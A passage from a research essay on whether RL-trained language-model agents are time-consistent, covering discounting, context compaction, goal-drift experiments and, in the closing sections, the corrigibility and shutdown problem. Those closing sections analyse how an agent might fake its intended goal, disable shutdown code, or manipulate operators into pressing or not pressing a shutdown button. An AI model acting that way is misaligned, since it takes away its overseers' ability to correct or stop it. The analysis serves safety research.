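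A KL penalty depends on the model's probabilities as well as on what it wrote, so it isn't a fixed score for the episode. It still splits in the way the proof requires if developers measure the divergence over the agent's own text, because the total then equals the divergence up to any point plus the expected divergence of what follows. An agent that re-optimises at that point faces the same trade-off with the same penalty weight.

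Critic-based training contains another factor, λ, that looks like a discount. A token's credit is the sum of the later changes in the critic's prediction, each multiplied by γλ for every token of distance. If the critic is exact, every λ gives the same credit on average, so λ doesn't alter the objective. It sets how much the credit relies on the critic rather than the actual grade. Hou and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use λ = 1 − 1/(1.5 × l), where l is the length of the response. The actual grade then has a weight of about e^(−2/3), or 0.51, in the first token's credit, whether the response has 1,000 tokens or 100,000.

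Some developers discount rewards, usually per turn, to make agents finish faster. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a web-research agent that takes 23 steps on average, gives step i of a correct attempt a reward of r × γ^(T − i), where r is the grade and T is the number of steps. Moonshot doesn't publish γ. If γ were 0.95, the first step of a 23-step attempt would receive about a third of the grade. If wrong answers earn zero, this is exponential discounting and therefore time-consistent.

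The agent's choices would be time-inconsistent if the reward for a right answer were discounted but the penalty for a wrong one were not. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward and penalty are both 1. A quick answer takes one more step and is right 70% of the time, while a careful one takes six more steps and is right 85% of the time. When the agent reaches the choice, the quick answer is worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.33 and the careful one 0.85 × 0.53 − 0.15 = 0.30. Ten steps earlier, the discounted reward is smaller but the penalty is the same, so the quick answer is worth −0.08 and the careful one 0.01. The agent would therefore plan to answer carefully but answer quickly when it reached the choice.

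*Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) trains coding agents with rewards that in effect have different discount factors. The pass-or-fail grade credits every turn, as if γ = 1. Penalties for long responses and tool errors, up to 0.25 per turn, affect only the turn that incurs them, as if γ = 0. Pitis showed with the agent that works or plays that combining different discount factors can reverse a plan.

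For example, ignoring the later rescaling of credits, an agent could face two routes. Route A raises its chance of passing by 0.2, but only if it writes a long response at the next turn. Route B raises it by 0.1 without a long response. At the first turn, the penalty for the long response doesn't count, so A looks better. At the second, the penalty of 0.25 exceeds the gain of 0.2, so the agent doesn't write the long response and gains nothing from A. Since the credit for choosing A depends on what the agent does afterwards, training should eventually steer it to B.

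Experiments suggest that developers have little reason to discount heavily. In *GEM* (2025), a small model learned to guess a number between 1 and 50, and a smaller γ did bring it closer to the roughly 5.6 guesses that repeated halving requires. According to the paper, GRPO can't use such a discount, so developers who use it adjust the maximum number of turns instead. On harder tasks, discounting lowered success rates. Ma and colleagues found that γ = 1 beat γ = 0.95 by about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points of completed tasks for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, because the discounted agents took fewer turns and failed the hard tasks. *Back to the Definition* (2026) raised γ from 0.8 to 0.99, and success on a simulated shopping site rose from 76.3% to 81.0%.

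Reversals from discounting should therefore be rare in these agents. This conclusion is based mainly on open models and published research. Companies with closed models disclose much less, and researchers who test those models often don't know how they were trained.

### Full, compacted and divided context

An agent that sees its whole record has perfect recall. It may not know what is in a file it hasn't opened, but it remembers everything it has read and done, so the result for planning over beliefs applies. Newer models can hold a lot of text at once, such as *Kimi K3* (2026) with its context window of a million tokens. But long jobs still overflow the smaller windows that developers use in training, and the program running the agent must then discard part of the record.

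The usual solution is compaction, which replaces most of the record with a summary. Li and colleagues describe one method of doing this.

1. The agent has a window of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens. When fewer than 10,240 remain, the program asks the model for a summary covering the goal, completed actions, unresolved errors and plausible next steps.
2. The agent continues from its standing instructions, the summary and the last two turns in full.
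3. This can happen up to three times in one attempt.
4. The final grade trains the summaries along with everything else the model wrote.

Li and colleagues tested how much the summary matters by changing the model that wrote the summaries while keeping the working model fixed. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the working model solved 49.0% with the worst summariser and 55.5% with the best. That difference of 13 tasks is suggestive but not large.

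A lost detail can also make an agent abandon its plan. Suppose a coding agent finds that the obvious fix occasionally corrupts a data file, and decides on a slower fix. If its summary mentions only the bug, the obvious fix looks best afterwards and the agent switches to it, although an agent with the full record would keep to the slower one. If the summary includes the instruction "use the slower fix", the agent follows its plan even if the summary omits the reason. The instruction works like the order that Piccione and Rubinstein's field officer can send without describing the enemy's position.

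Training on the final grade encourages such summaries, since good ones lead to more passing attempts. Cursor trains its agent this way and finds that the agent's own summaries lead to fewer errors than those from a separate summarising prompt. *AutoCompact* (2026) found that training on outcomes alone also improved a coding agent's choice of when to compact. But the final grade is a weak signal for any single summary. *RECAP* (2026) notes that a compaction's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further compactions, and proposes a separate signal that evaluates each compaction directly.

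Agents can recover details lost in compaction if the original text is archived. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to compact and gave them an archive from which they could retrieve the original text. With a 32,000-token window, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56% of 90 document questions, against 21% when the program compacted automatically. It went back to the archive after 19% of its compactions, while Kimi K3 did so after 7%. An agent can only look up what it knows to be missing, so the archive helps least when the agent has forgotten a reason and the summary doesn't hint at it.

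Length penalties may lead agents to discard more context than necessary. Kimi K3 first compacted its context at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token window when it wasn't instructed to wait until the window was 85% full. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored about 8 points below the automatic method at that window size and above. Devoto and colleagues suggest that Kimi K3's training, which penalised overly long attempts, taught it to save tokens even when it had room, but they don't test this explanation.

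An agent's memory can also differ between training and use. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) speed up the training of research agents by cutting each attempt into chunks and keeping only the question, the first plan and the last few turns of reasoning. In use, the agent has its full context. It performs nearly as well as an agent trained on full records and takes about half as long to train, but its policy was fitted to less context than it has in use.

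A hidden budget matters less if the agent remembers how many turns it has taken, because it can then update its beliefs about the limit. If the limit is either 50 or 200 turns, an agent still running at turn 51 can infer that the limit is 200. It can't infer this from a summary that leaves out the turn count. *BAGEN* (2026) found that most models underestimate how many tokens they will use.

Developers can show the agent its budget. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do machine-learning research, the agent sees how much of its budget each call used and can check what remains at any time. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) uses the budget to discourage long answers. The model answers several problems within one token limit and is graded on the share it gets right, so wasted reasoning on one problem can leave too few tokens to answer another. The model still receives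 a single score for the whole episode.

Splitting a job among several agents also divides the memory among them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model that can break a task into parts and run them concurrently through an "Agent Swarm". Each sub-agent works in an isolated context, which keeps any one context from overflowing, according to the blog post *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*. The post reports that the swarm scored 78.4% on a web-search test, compared with 60.6% for a single agent.

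A team of sub-agents that shares one final grade is in a position like the absent-minded driver's. As with the driver, whether a sub-agent sees a reason to leave the best team plan depends on whether it treats the others' behaviour as fixed. These sources report no tests of whether sub-agents do so.

### Does the grading rule change?

The grading rule changes often during training, but the changes happen between training steps. As it trains its model, Cursor watches for unwanted habits and adds rewards that discourage them. At one stage, the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the length penalty for correct answers depends on how often the model solves the problem, so the penalty becomes stricter as the model improves.

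*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) switches a length penalty on and off in phases while training a model to judge code. During the active phases, an attempt that earns at least 0.9 loses 0.6 if it is longer than the upper-quartile length of the best attempts in its group, which all work on the same task, and at least a quarter of the group ties for the top grade. When the penalty stayed on throughout, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and the success rate fell from 62.3% to 59.1%, probably because the model explored less. The length threshold depends on other attempts, which an agent can't see or affect while it works.

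All of these schemes grade each attempt at the end, under one rule that applies to the whole attempt. A new instruction from the user mid-task doesn't change this, because the instruction is part of the text the agent sees and the same rule covers it.

Asynchronous training, in which the model keeps improving while attempts are under way, creates a borderline case. An attempt can begin under one grading rule and end under another. Only the later rule determines the grade, so the agent still faces one objective, although its behaviour may reflect the earlier rule. Cursor's system can also replace the model's weights during an attempt, so the earlier and later parts of the attempt come from slightly different policies. This keeps the training data up to date and happens only during training.

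### Approximation

A trained language model is never exactly optimal. Some causes change the objective so that a different policy would be best, while others only keep the model from reaching the best policy.

Errors in a learned baseline mostly add noise to the gradient. If the baseline depends only on the text before a token, an error in it shifts the credit of every possible next token equally. Token probabilities must add up to 1, so the effects of these shifts on the gradient cancel on average. When λ is below 1, a bad critic also adds a small bias.

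Noise can still ruin a training run. Hou and colleagues attribute the instability of single-attempt training mainly to inaccurate critics, whose noisy credits lead to destructive updates. They update the critic twice for each update of the model and freeze part of the critic's network. Their method raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 29.8%. In their tests, GRPO with the same stabilising rule reached 27.0%, while ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps.

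The best baseline seems to depend on the task. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO did better on single-answer reasoning, while a critic with one attempt per task did better on multi-turn agent work. Their method uses group averages while the critic is still unreliable, then switches to the critic. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use neither a group average nor a critic, and compare each attempt with the average of its batch. Training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a small model.

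Limited exploration also doesn't change the objective. In a GRPO group where every attempt fails, all credits are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, a group of 8 attempts contains a success with probability 7.7%, and a group of 32, the size used in *K2-Horizon*, with probability 27.5%. Ma and colleagues reduce the problem by running the task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewarding partial progress. From any turn onward, these extra rewards add up to the final progress minus the progress already made, so they give the model no reason to revise its plan partway through.

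Cursor reports that both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose during its training. This suggests that its model learned to reach new solutions, although some researchers have argued that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find.

Training also stops long before the policy converges, often after a few hundred or a few thousand updates. With γ = 1, the earlier bound on hidden shortfalls in rare situations becomes δ/p, so a coding agent one percentage point below the best possible pass rate could fail every time in a situation that arises in one attempt in a hundred. An optimal planner taking over in that situation would choose differently to correct the agent's mistake, not because its preferences had changed.

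Other choices do move the optimum, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose every attempt at an easy task passes, and the length penalty leaves half with a reward of 1.00 and half with 0.99. GRPO then assigns credits of +1 and −1, the same as if half had passed and half had failed. The 0.01 penalty therefore affects the weights as strongly as correctness does. Because one network handles every task, the model may give up correct answers on hard tasks to get shorter answers on easy ones. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason.

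Limited network capacity can also change the optimal policy, since the best policy a network can represent may depend on the point from which the return is measured. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training specialists and then replacing the mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the final model learns to imitate the specialists' outputs on text that it generates itself. Distillation doesn't maximise a return, so the final model's time consistency depends on the specialists' consistency and how closely it imitates them. DeepSeek trained the specialists with a different length penalty and context window for each of three effort settings.

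### Earlier game-playing agents

OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in April 2019, discounted future rewards. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, per step of roughly 0.13 seconds, so at the start of an average 40-minute game, a reward at the end had only about 5% of its full weight. The agent also received rewards during the game, such as for destroying towers.

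Within a game of Dota 2, OpenAI's agent discounted rewards exponentially, so its objective was time-consistent. OpenAI raised the discount factor during training, which changed the objective between versions of the agent. But training took ten months and a game lasted under an hour, so the discount factor stayed the same throughout nearly every game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports that the developers performed "surgery" on the system about once every two weeks.

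Memory was the larger weakness. Each of the five players had a recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size set of numbers, and training adjusted it by looking back only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. Training therefore did little to directly teach the network to store facts that would matter minutes later. Summaries cause the same difficulty for language-model agents. OpenAI Five still won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games, so an agent can play extremely well without meeting the conditions of the guarantee.

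### The failures compared

| Failure | Does it apply? | How strongly? | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-exponential discounting | Rarely | Weakly, where penalties reach only one turn or shrink differently from the grade | Stated values of γ = 1 from Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues, the survey by Yang and colleagues, and the proof for fixed scores; closed models are unknown |
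| Partial observability with full context | No | Not at all while the whole record fits | The proof for perfect recall |
| Compacted context | Yes | Probably the strongest of the four in long tasks | Performance tests by Li and colleagues and Devoto and colleagues; the link to reversed plans is an argument, not a measurement |
| Hidden budget | Only if the agent loses count | Weakly | The proof for beliefs |
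| Work split among agents | Possibly | Unknown | The analogy with imperfect recall |
| Reward change within an episode | Not found | Only between training steps | Training descriptions in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* and *Beyond the Verdict* |
| Noisy baselines, early stopping, little exploration | Yes | Always present, size unknown; they affect the distance from the optimum | Training runs by Hou and colleagues and the bound δ/p |
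| Standardised credits, limited networks | Yes | Unknown; they can change the optimum | Arithmetic, and Cursor's reason for leaving out the standard deviation |

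## Measured time consistency in trained language models

Few studies directly measure time consistency in language-model agents, so the case that they are time-consistent rests mostly on proofs and descriptions of their training. Researchers have asked models to choose between sums of money due on different dates and have watched agents pursue an assigned goal through long simulations. They have rarely compared what an agent planned to do at a later point with what it chooses when it replans at that point.

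### Discount curves from choices about money

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The delayed sum ranged from $500 to $30,000. For each delay, they estimated the sum at which the model was indifferent between the two options. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in two years, for example, money two years away has a weight of 0.5. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to the weights.

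GPT-4o's discount weights followed the hyperbolic curve closely and the exponential one poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general capability while the exponential fit got worse. This trend covers only models whose answers produced a consistent curve, because the researchers excluded the rest. The sooner option was always immediate, so the experiment didn't test whether a model would reverse its choice as both dates came closer.

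A hyperbolic discount curve measured from a single date doesn't prove that an agent is inconsistent. Suppose a model treats delay as a constant monthly risk, of unknown size, that the money will never arrive. Averaging over the possible risks can give a reward t months away a weight of 1/(1 + t). If the offer still stands after s months, the risk is probably small, and the weight of a reward t months later becomes (1 + s)/(1 + s + t). This multiplies every original weight by 1 + s, so the model's ranking of plans doesn't change.

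Other studies disagree about how steeply models discount. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted hyperbolic curves to choices with delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in small Qwen3 models, using a standard questionnaire from psychology. In the formula 1/(1 + kt), with t in days, k was below 0.005 for the models and about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 due in 30 days is worth at least $87 to the models and about $72 to people. Step-by-step reasoning made the 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and the 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

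*Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries on two parameters. δ is the discount factor per period, and β is an extra weight on everything that isn't immediate. An agent that measures delays from the present each time it decides is time-consistent only if β is 1. The models clustered at the patient end of both scales. Gemini's median β was 1.13, and an agent with such weights could plan to collect a reward on a certain date and then postpone it when the date came. Four models had a δ above 1, so they valued the same sum more if it came later. The study takes this as a sign that their answers may not reflect coherent reasoning.

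Some models may have no discount function to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a smaller sum today or a larger one later, and varied the delay and the premium for waiting. Most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't respond to delay and premium in the steady way that discounting requires. This result is easier to reconcile with the hyperbolic trend because Mazeika and colleagues excluded such models.

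Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can apply a deadline, a more basic skill than having a stable discount rate. They gave each model a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the first option can pay out in time. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model picked the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two versions of GPT-5.4 and o3 chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models used a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

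### Why a model might answer like a person

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and people tend to discount hyperbolically. Some of that text also describes this tendency. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model switched to the later payment when the sooner one fell to 16 cents, and explained the switch as a common pattern in how people choose, "often exhibiting hyperbolic discounting". A model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of the cause, but this one suggests imitation. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that GPT was more patient when asked in languages whose grammar marks the future only weakly. A fixed discount function inside the model wouldn't depend on the language of the question.

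Later training may make language models imitate human preferences more closely. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked several model families six questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer, which is irrational by the standard of expected utility theory, to four of them, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. Bini and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that larger models answer more like people partly because developers train them on human ratings of their answers.

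When a developer trains a coding agent with γ = 1 and one grade at the end of each task, the grade doesn't depend on whether the model chooses $100 today or $110 next month. The same network can therefore give hyperbolic answers to questions about money and still follow an undiscounted policy on coding tasks. The money in these questions is also imaginary, so an impatient answer is penalized in training only if someone rates it badly.

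Mazeika and colleagues placed questions about preferences inside long software-engineering logs and compared the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with those they gave without the logs. The models' stated preferences barely changed, including when the researchers revealed the logs in ten stages. This shows that technical text doesn't disturb the models' stated values, but because the questions had nothing to do with the software, it provides little evidence about whether an agent would stick to a plan for fixing the software.

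### The same choice, early and late

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for hyperbolic reversals by offering the same pair of rewards twice, once with the smaller available immediately and once with both far in the future. Bini and colleagues do the same with the pair that Lattimore and Hutter mention, $100, or $110 a day later. Their totals for the six preference questions combine choices about risk and time, so they don't alone show how many models reversed.

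Whether a pair of choices reveals hyperbolic discounting depends heavily on the rewards and delays used. A model with k = 0.004, within the range that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report, would choose $110 tomorrow over $100 today, and would make the same choice if both dates were a month later. This test would not detect its hyperbolic discounting, because these amounts and delays produce a reversal only when k is above 0.1. If the $110 came 30 days after the $100 instead, the same model would take $100 today, since the $110 would be worth about $98 to it. If both dates were a year later, it would choose the $110, which would have a present value of $42.64, compared with $40.65 for the $100.

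Even a clear reversal on such a pair of questions is indirect evidence of time inconsistency, because researchers ask both on the same day. They learn how the model ranks distant rewards, but not what it would choose after waiting.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children a treat now or a larger one later. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim 1 point and end the episode, or wait. Waiting until the end earned 2 points. The researchers ran 84,540 episodes with eight models, all from 2024 or 2025. They report that 17.6% of the agents claimed early, although their counts (14,025 of 84,540) give 16.6%. About 6% claimed at the first step.

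The remaining early claims, about 11% of episodes, came from agents that had waited at least once. Discounting can't easily explain them. An agent that waits at the first step, intending to wait to the end, prefers 2 points about 20 steps away to 1 point now. At the tenth step, the 2 points are about ten steps away and the 1 point is still immediate, so waiting is even more attractive under any discount function that falls with delay, including a hyperbolic one.

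Chance could explain much of it. Models usually pick their words at random from a probability distribution, and an agent with a constant 0.7% chance of claiming at each later step would still end about 11% of episodes that way. The instructions may also have contributed, because in some episodes they told the agent that it was a child or that it craved marshmallows, which made giving in part of the role. Agents playing children mostly gave impulse as their reason (53.8% of claims), while those playing old people mostly weighed costs and benefits (63.8%). Among claims in the last six steps, 19.7% cited fatigue or boredom, which seems to fit a person in the original experiment better than a program choosing between 1 point and 2.

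The researchers didn't ask agents for a plan at the start, so they can't tell whether an agent that claimed early abandoned a plan to wait or had always planned to claim early. An agent's written reasoning would be an imperfect substitute for a stated plan. Among agents that claimed early, those whose reasoning had the most words such as "because", "if" and "but" argued both for waiting and for claiming in 1.89% of cases, compared with 0.43% for those with the fewest. The correlation between using such words and arguing both sides was very weak, at 0.04.

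### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from the objective in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied it in a simulated investment fund. The instructions give the agent one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while emails and news articles argue for pursuing profit instead. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget that the agent invests according to its goal, compared with a run without this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

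Four models from 2024 ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Stating more forcefully that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. Some of the drift may be a response to information, since an agent might reasonably consider a complaint from a pension fund. The emails never ordered the agent to change its goal, but a one-line goal also doesn't specify how to treat such a complaint.

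In another version of the task, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a target size and then switch to reducing emissions. All four models drifted more when the first phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell shares left over from the first phase. An agent that drifts here keeps its old behaviour when its plan calls for a change, which is almost the opposite of the hyperbolic courier's mistake.

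Arike and colleagues tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same total length, so that the goal was equally far back in the text, drift was much lower in almost every case. When they restored the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant. Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the drift, since the record stayed in the agent's context. A policy that copies its own past when it should change is better described as a poor approximation to the best policy for its instructions.

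In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation on newer models, with a stronger statement of the goal. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because they measure the agent's current portfolio, so an agent's score could return to zero after a mistake.

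The newer models often failed when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and then gave its record to another model, which continued for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when allowed to reason first, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only the two GPT-5 models reliably recovered. When the record also included a planned change of goal after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old shares.

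This is a failure to follow instructions, but it isn't time inconsistency. The takeover puts a model in a history that its own behaviour would hardly ever produce, like the courier moved to the yard, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The results also depend on the task. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients. There were only ten runs in the trading simulation and five in the emergency room.

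Menon and colleagues also changed the goal by rewriting the system prompt after 15 steps, without telling the agent. The GPT and Gemini models immediately adopted the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned first. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently continued with the old one. A time-consistent agent could do either, since time consistency is guaranteed only while the objective is fixed.

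### Interrupting a model to ask for a new plan

The closest comparison between the course a model is following and the one it chooses when it plans again comes from an older paper, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024). Lucassen, Henry and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that gets better at dropping bad strategies might also drop the goals its developers gave it. Their first experiment used quadratic equations.

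1. They told the model to start by factoring the equation and to change to the quadratic formula only if necessary.
2. Another model read the solution and marked where the first one had changed method.
3. At intervals through the solution, they stopped the text and asked the first model whether it should now change its approach.
4. They lined up the solutions at the actual change and plotted how often the model recommended changing before and after it.

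If a model changed method exactly when it would recommend doing so on reconsideration, it would recommend a change 100% of the time at the switch and never elsewhere. GPT-4 recommended a change noticeably more often just before it changed method, but GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern. Changing method after factoring fails is consistent with a good plan, because the model is responding to information. The informative steps for time consistency are those where the model recommends a change but its solution continues as before.

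The experiment can't measure that stretch precisely. Several wordings of the interrupting question seemed equally reasonable but gave significantly different answers, and the researchers picked one arbitrarily. The question may also prompt doubts the model wouldn't otherwise have had. The researchers meant to use only equations that can't be factored, but both solutions printed in the paper involve equations that can be. In one of these solutions, GPT-3.5-turbo had already found the correct roots, 13 and 3, when it recommended another method.

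Lucassen and colleagues also asked the models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove a cycle whenever the researchers pointed one out. Mazeika and colleagues later found that cycles occurred less than 1% of the time in the largest models they tested. A model without cycles could still reverse a plan, because a cycle is an inconsistency between answers at one moment.

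### What a clean test would need

A test could use a coding task with one decision partway through, such as whether to submit a partial solution for 5 points or continue for a full solution worth 8.

1. **A fixed objective.** The instructions give the score in points and state that it is counted once, at the end. They include no role to play, and nobody argues for another goal during the task.
2. **The same information.** The agent learns at the start everything it will know at the decision. If chance is involved, the researchers ask for a choice under each possible outcome and compare only the one that happens. The agent must reach the decision through its own behaviour, without taking over another model's record.
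3. **A separate plan.** One copy of the model states its choice at the start. Another copy, which never sees that answer, works its way to the decision and chooses. If the agent could see its own plan, it might simply copy it, and the test would then measure whether it is resolute.
4. **A control for memory.** Some agents keep the full record and others continue from a summary.
5. **A control for interruption.** If the researchers stop the agent to question it, they also stop other agents at the same point with a neutral question, and let some run without stopping.
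6. **Enough repetitions.** Suppose a model chooses the full solution 90% of the time both when planning and when acting. Two independent samples will still disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), with no change in its preferences. The researchers should compare the two rates instead of single pairs of answers. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% reliably, they need about 200 runs in each group.
7. **Varied rewards and delays.** A hyperbolic agent reverses only within a certain range of rewards, as with the gym membership, so one pair of values could easily miss it.

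An agent that maximises a single undiscounted grade should show no gap between plan and choice when it has the full record, apart from noise. If a gap appeared only among agents working from summaries, the likely cause would be lost information. A gap among agents with the full record could come from discounting that restarts or from an imperfect policy. The researchers could separate these causes by adding the same number of routine steps before both rewards. Hyperbolic discounting that restarts would make the agent more willing to wait for the larger reward as steps were added, but there is no particular reason to expect that pattern from an imperfect policy.

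## From time consistency to resisting correction

An agent that keeps to its plan might still let its operators change that plan. The argument that it won't goes like this:

1. Training selects policies with a high expected return.
2. A policy with the highest possible return is time-consistent.
3. Trained agents come close to the highest possible return.
4. A time-consistent agent protects its plan from people who want to change it.
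5. So trained agents will tend to resist correction.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, make the best-known argument for the fourth step, and it doesn't rely on time consistency. They start from an agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function U, and apply Omohundro's reasoning that agents protect their goals. They write that general analysis suggests "almost all such agents are instrumentally motivated to preserve their preferences". This holds even if the agent learns that its programmers meant it to have another goal, because switching goals would score low under U. The agent might even pretend to have the intended goal until nobody could correct it.

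Shutdown is the simplest case of correction. It is easy to make a simple program stop when someone presses a button. Soares and colleagues expect trouble only from agents that can consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of pressing the button.

### What a high return shows

The second premise is a theorem, although agents that work from summaries don't fully meet its conditions. The first and third premises are less well supported, because a correction that never happened in training puts the agent in a state it never visited, like the courier in the yard. Including occasional corrections in training doesn't help much, since by the earlier bound an agent with a nearly optimal pass rate can still respond to a rare correction in any way.

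This doesn't show that the agent will obey. In unfamiliar situations, its network may carry over habits from familiar ones, where continuing with the task usually earned reward. The agent might then resist correction even if its policy isn't close to optimal in the states where operators intervene.

### Keeping a plan and protecting it

Time consistency doesn't determine how an agent responds when somebody replaces its objective, which is why the couriers could treat the clerk so differently.

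An agent can also resist correction without being time-consistent. A hyperbolic agent that is about to collect a reward will lose it if operators shut it down, so it has the same reason as a consistent agent to prevent the shutdown. Inconsistency can even give an agent a reason to accept outside control. The gym agent, for example, would pay for a device that forced it to exercise.

If training rewards an agent for stopping when its operators tell it to, the best plan includes stopping, and a time-consistent agent will stop when told. But the agent may still have a reason to influence whether the operators give the order. Soares and colleagues model this with an agent that acts, sees whether the operators press a shutdown button, and acts again. If they don't press it, the agent gets its ordinary reward. If they do, it gets a fixed reward c for shutting down and less for anything else, so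 it always shuts down.

| First action | Ordinary reward without a press | Chance of a press | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 0.5 | 5 + 0.5c |
| Discourage a press | 9 | 0.1 | 8.1 + 0.1c |
| Provoke a press | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9c |

If c is below 7.75, the agent does best by discouraging the programmers. If c is above 10.25, it does best by provoking them, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose. Between those values, it works normally. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist for any manipulative actions of this kind. In their simple model, setting c to the most the agent could earn without a press removes both incentives.

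The agent is time-consistent whatever the value of c, because it has one fixed objective and remembers everything. Whether it leaves the button alone depends on how c compares with the reward it could get by continuing. Designers would find that reward hard to estimate for an agent that does many kinds of work.

Soares and colleagues also consider penalising manipulation, but object that the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread. None of the designs they examine meets all their requirements.

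### How many reward functions allow correction

One can also ask how special a reward function has to be for its optimal policy to accept a correction. Suppose an agent plans a ten-step episode and is rewarded only for its final state, which can be A, B or C. At the first step it can disable the correction mechanism and then go to any of the three. Otherwise, its operators replace its policy with one that goes to A, and it has to follow the new policy. The agent knows all this when it plans.

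There are six ways to assign three different rewards to the three places. A has the highest reward in two of them, so accepting the correction is optimal for a third of the assignments. Even then, the agent could do equally well by disabling the mechanism and going to A itself. If the reward can also depend on whether the operators corrected the agent, there are four possible outcomes, and accepting is strictly best in a quarter of the assignments. With N places, the fractions are 1/N and 1/(N + 1). An agent that strictly prefers to be sent to A was already aiming for that outcome, so the correction hardly changes its goal.

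Operators usually also want the agent to accept whichever correction they choose. If the reward depends only on the place, A, B and C must all have the same reward, which leaves the agent with no reason to do anything in particular. If the reward also depends on whether a correction took place, the worst outcome after a correction has to be better than the best outcome without one. An agent with that reward would try to get its operators to correct it when they didn't intend to, as the agent in the last example did when c was too high.

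This result counts all assignments of rewards equally, but developers don't choose rewards at random, so 1/N is not the probability that a trained agent accepts correction. It also assumes that the reward arrives only at the end of the episode. An added penalty for disabling correction could prevent the agent from doing so, but would rule out only that act. Finally, the argument assumes that the operators' choice of correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. If it does, the agent has less reason to avoid correction but more reason to steer it.

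### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. In his setting, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. These actions change only the probability of a press. His First Theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
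- It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to evaluate its present actions.
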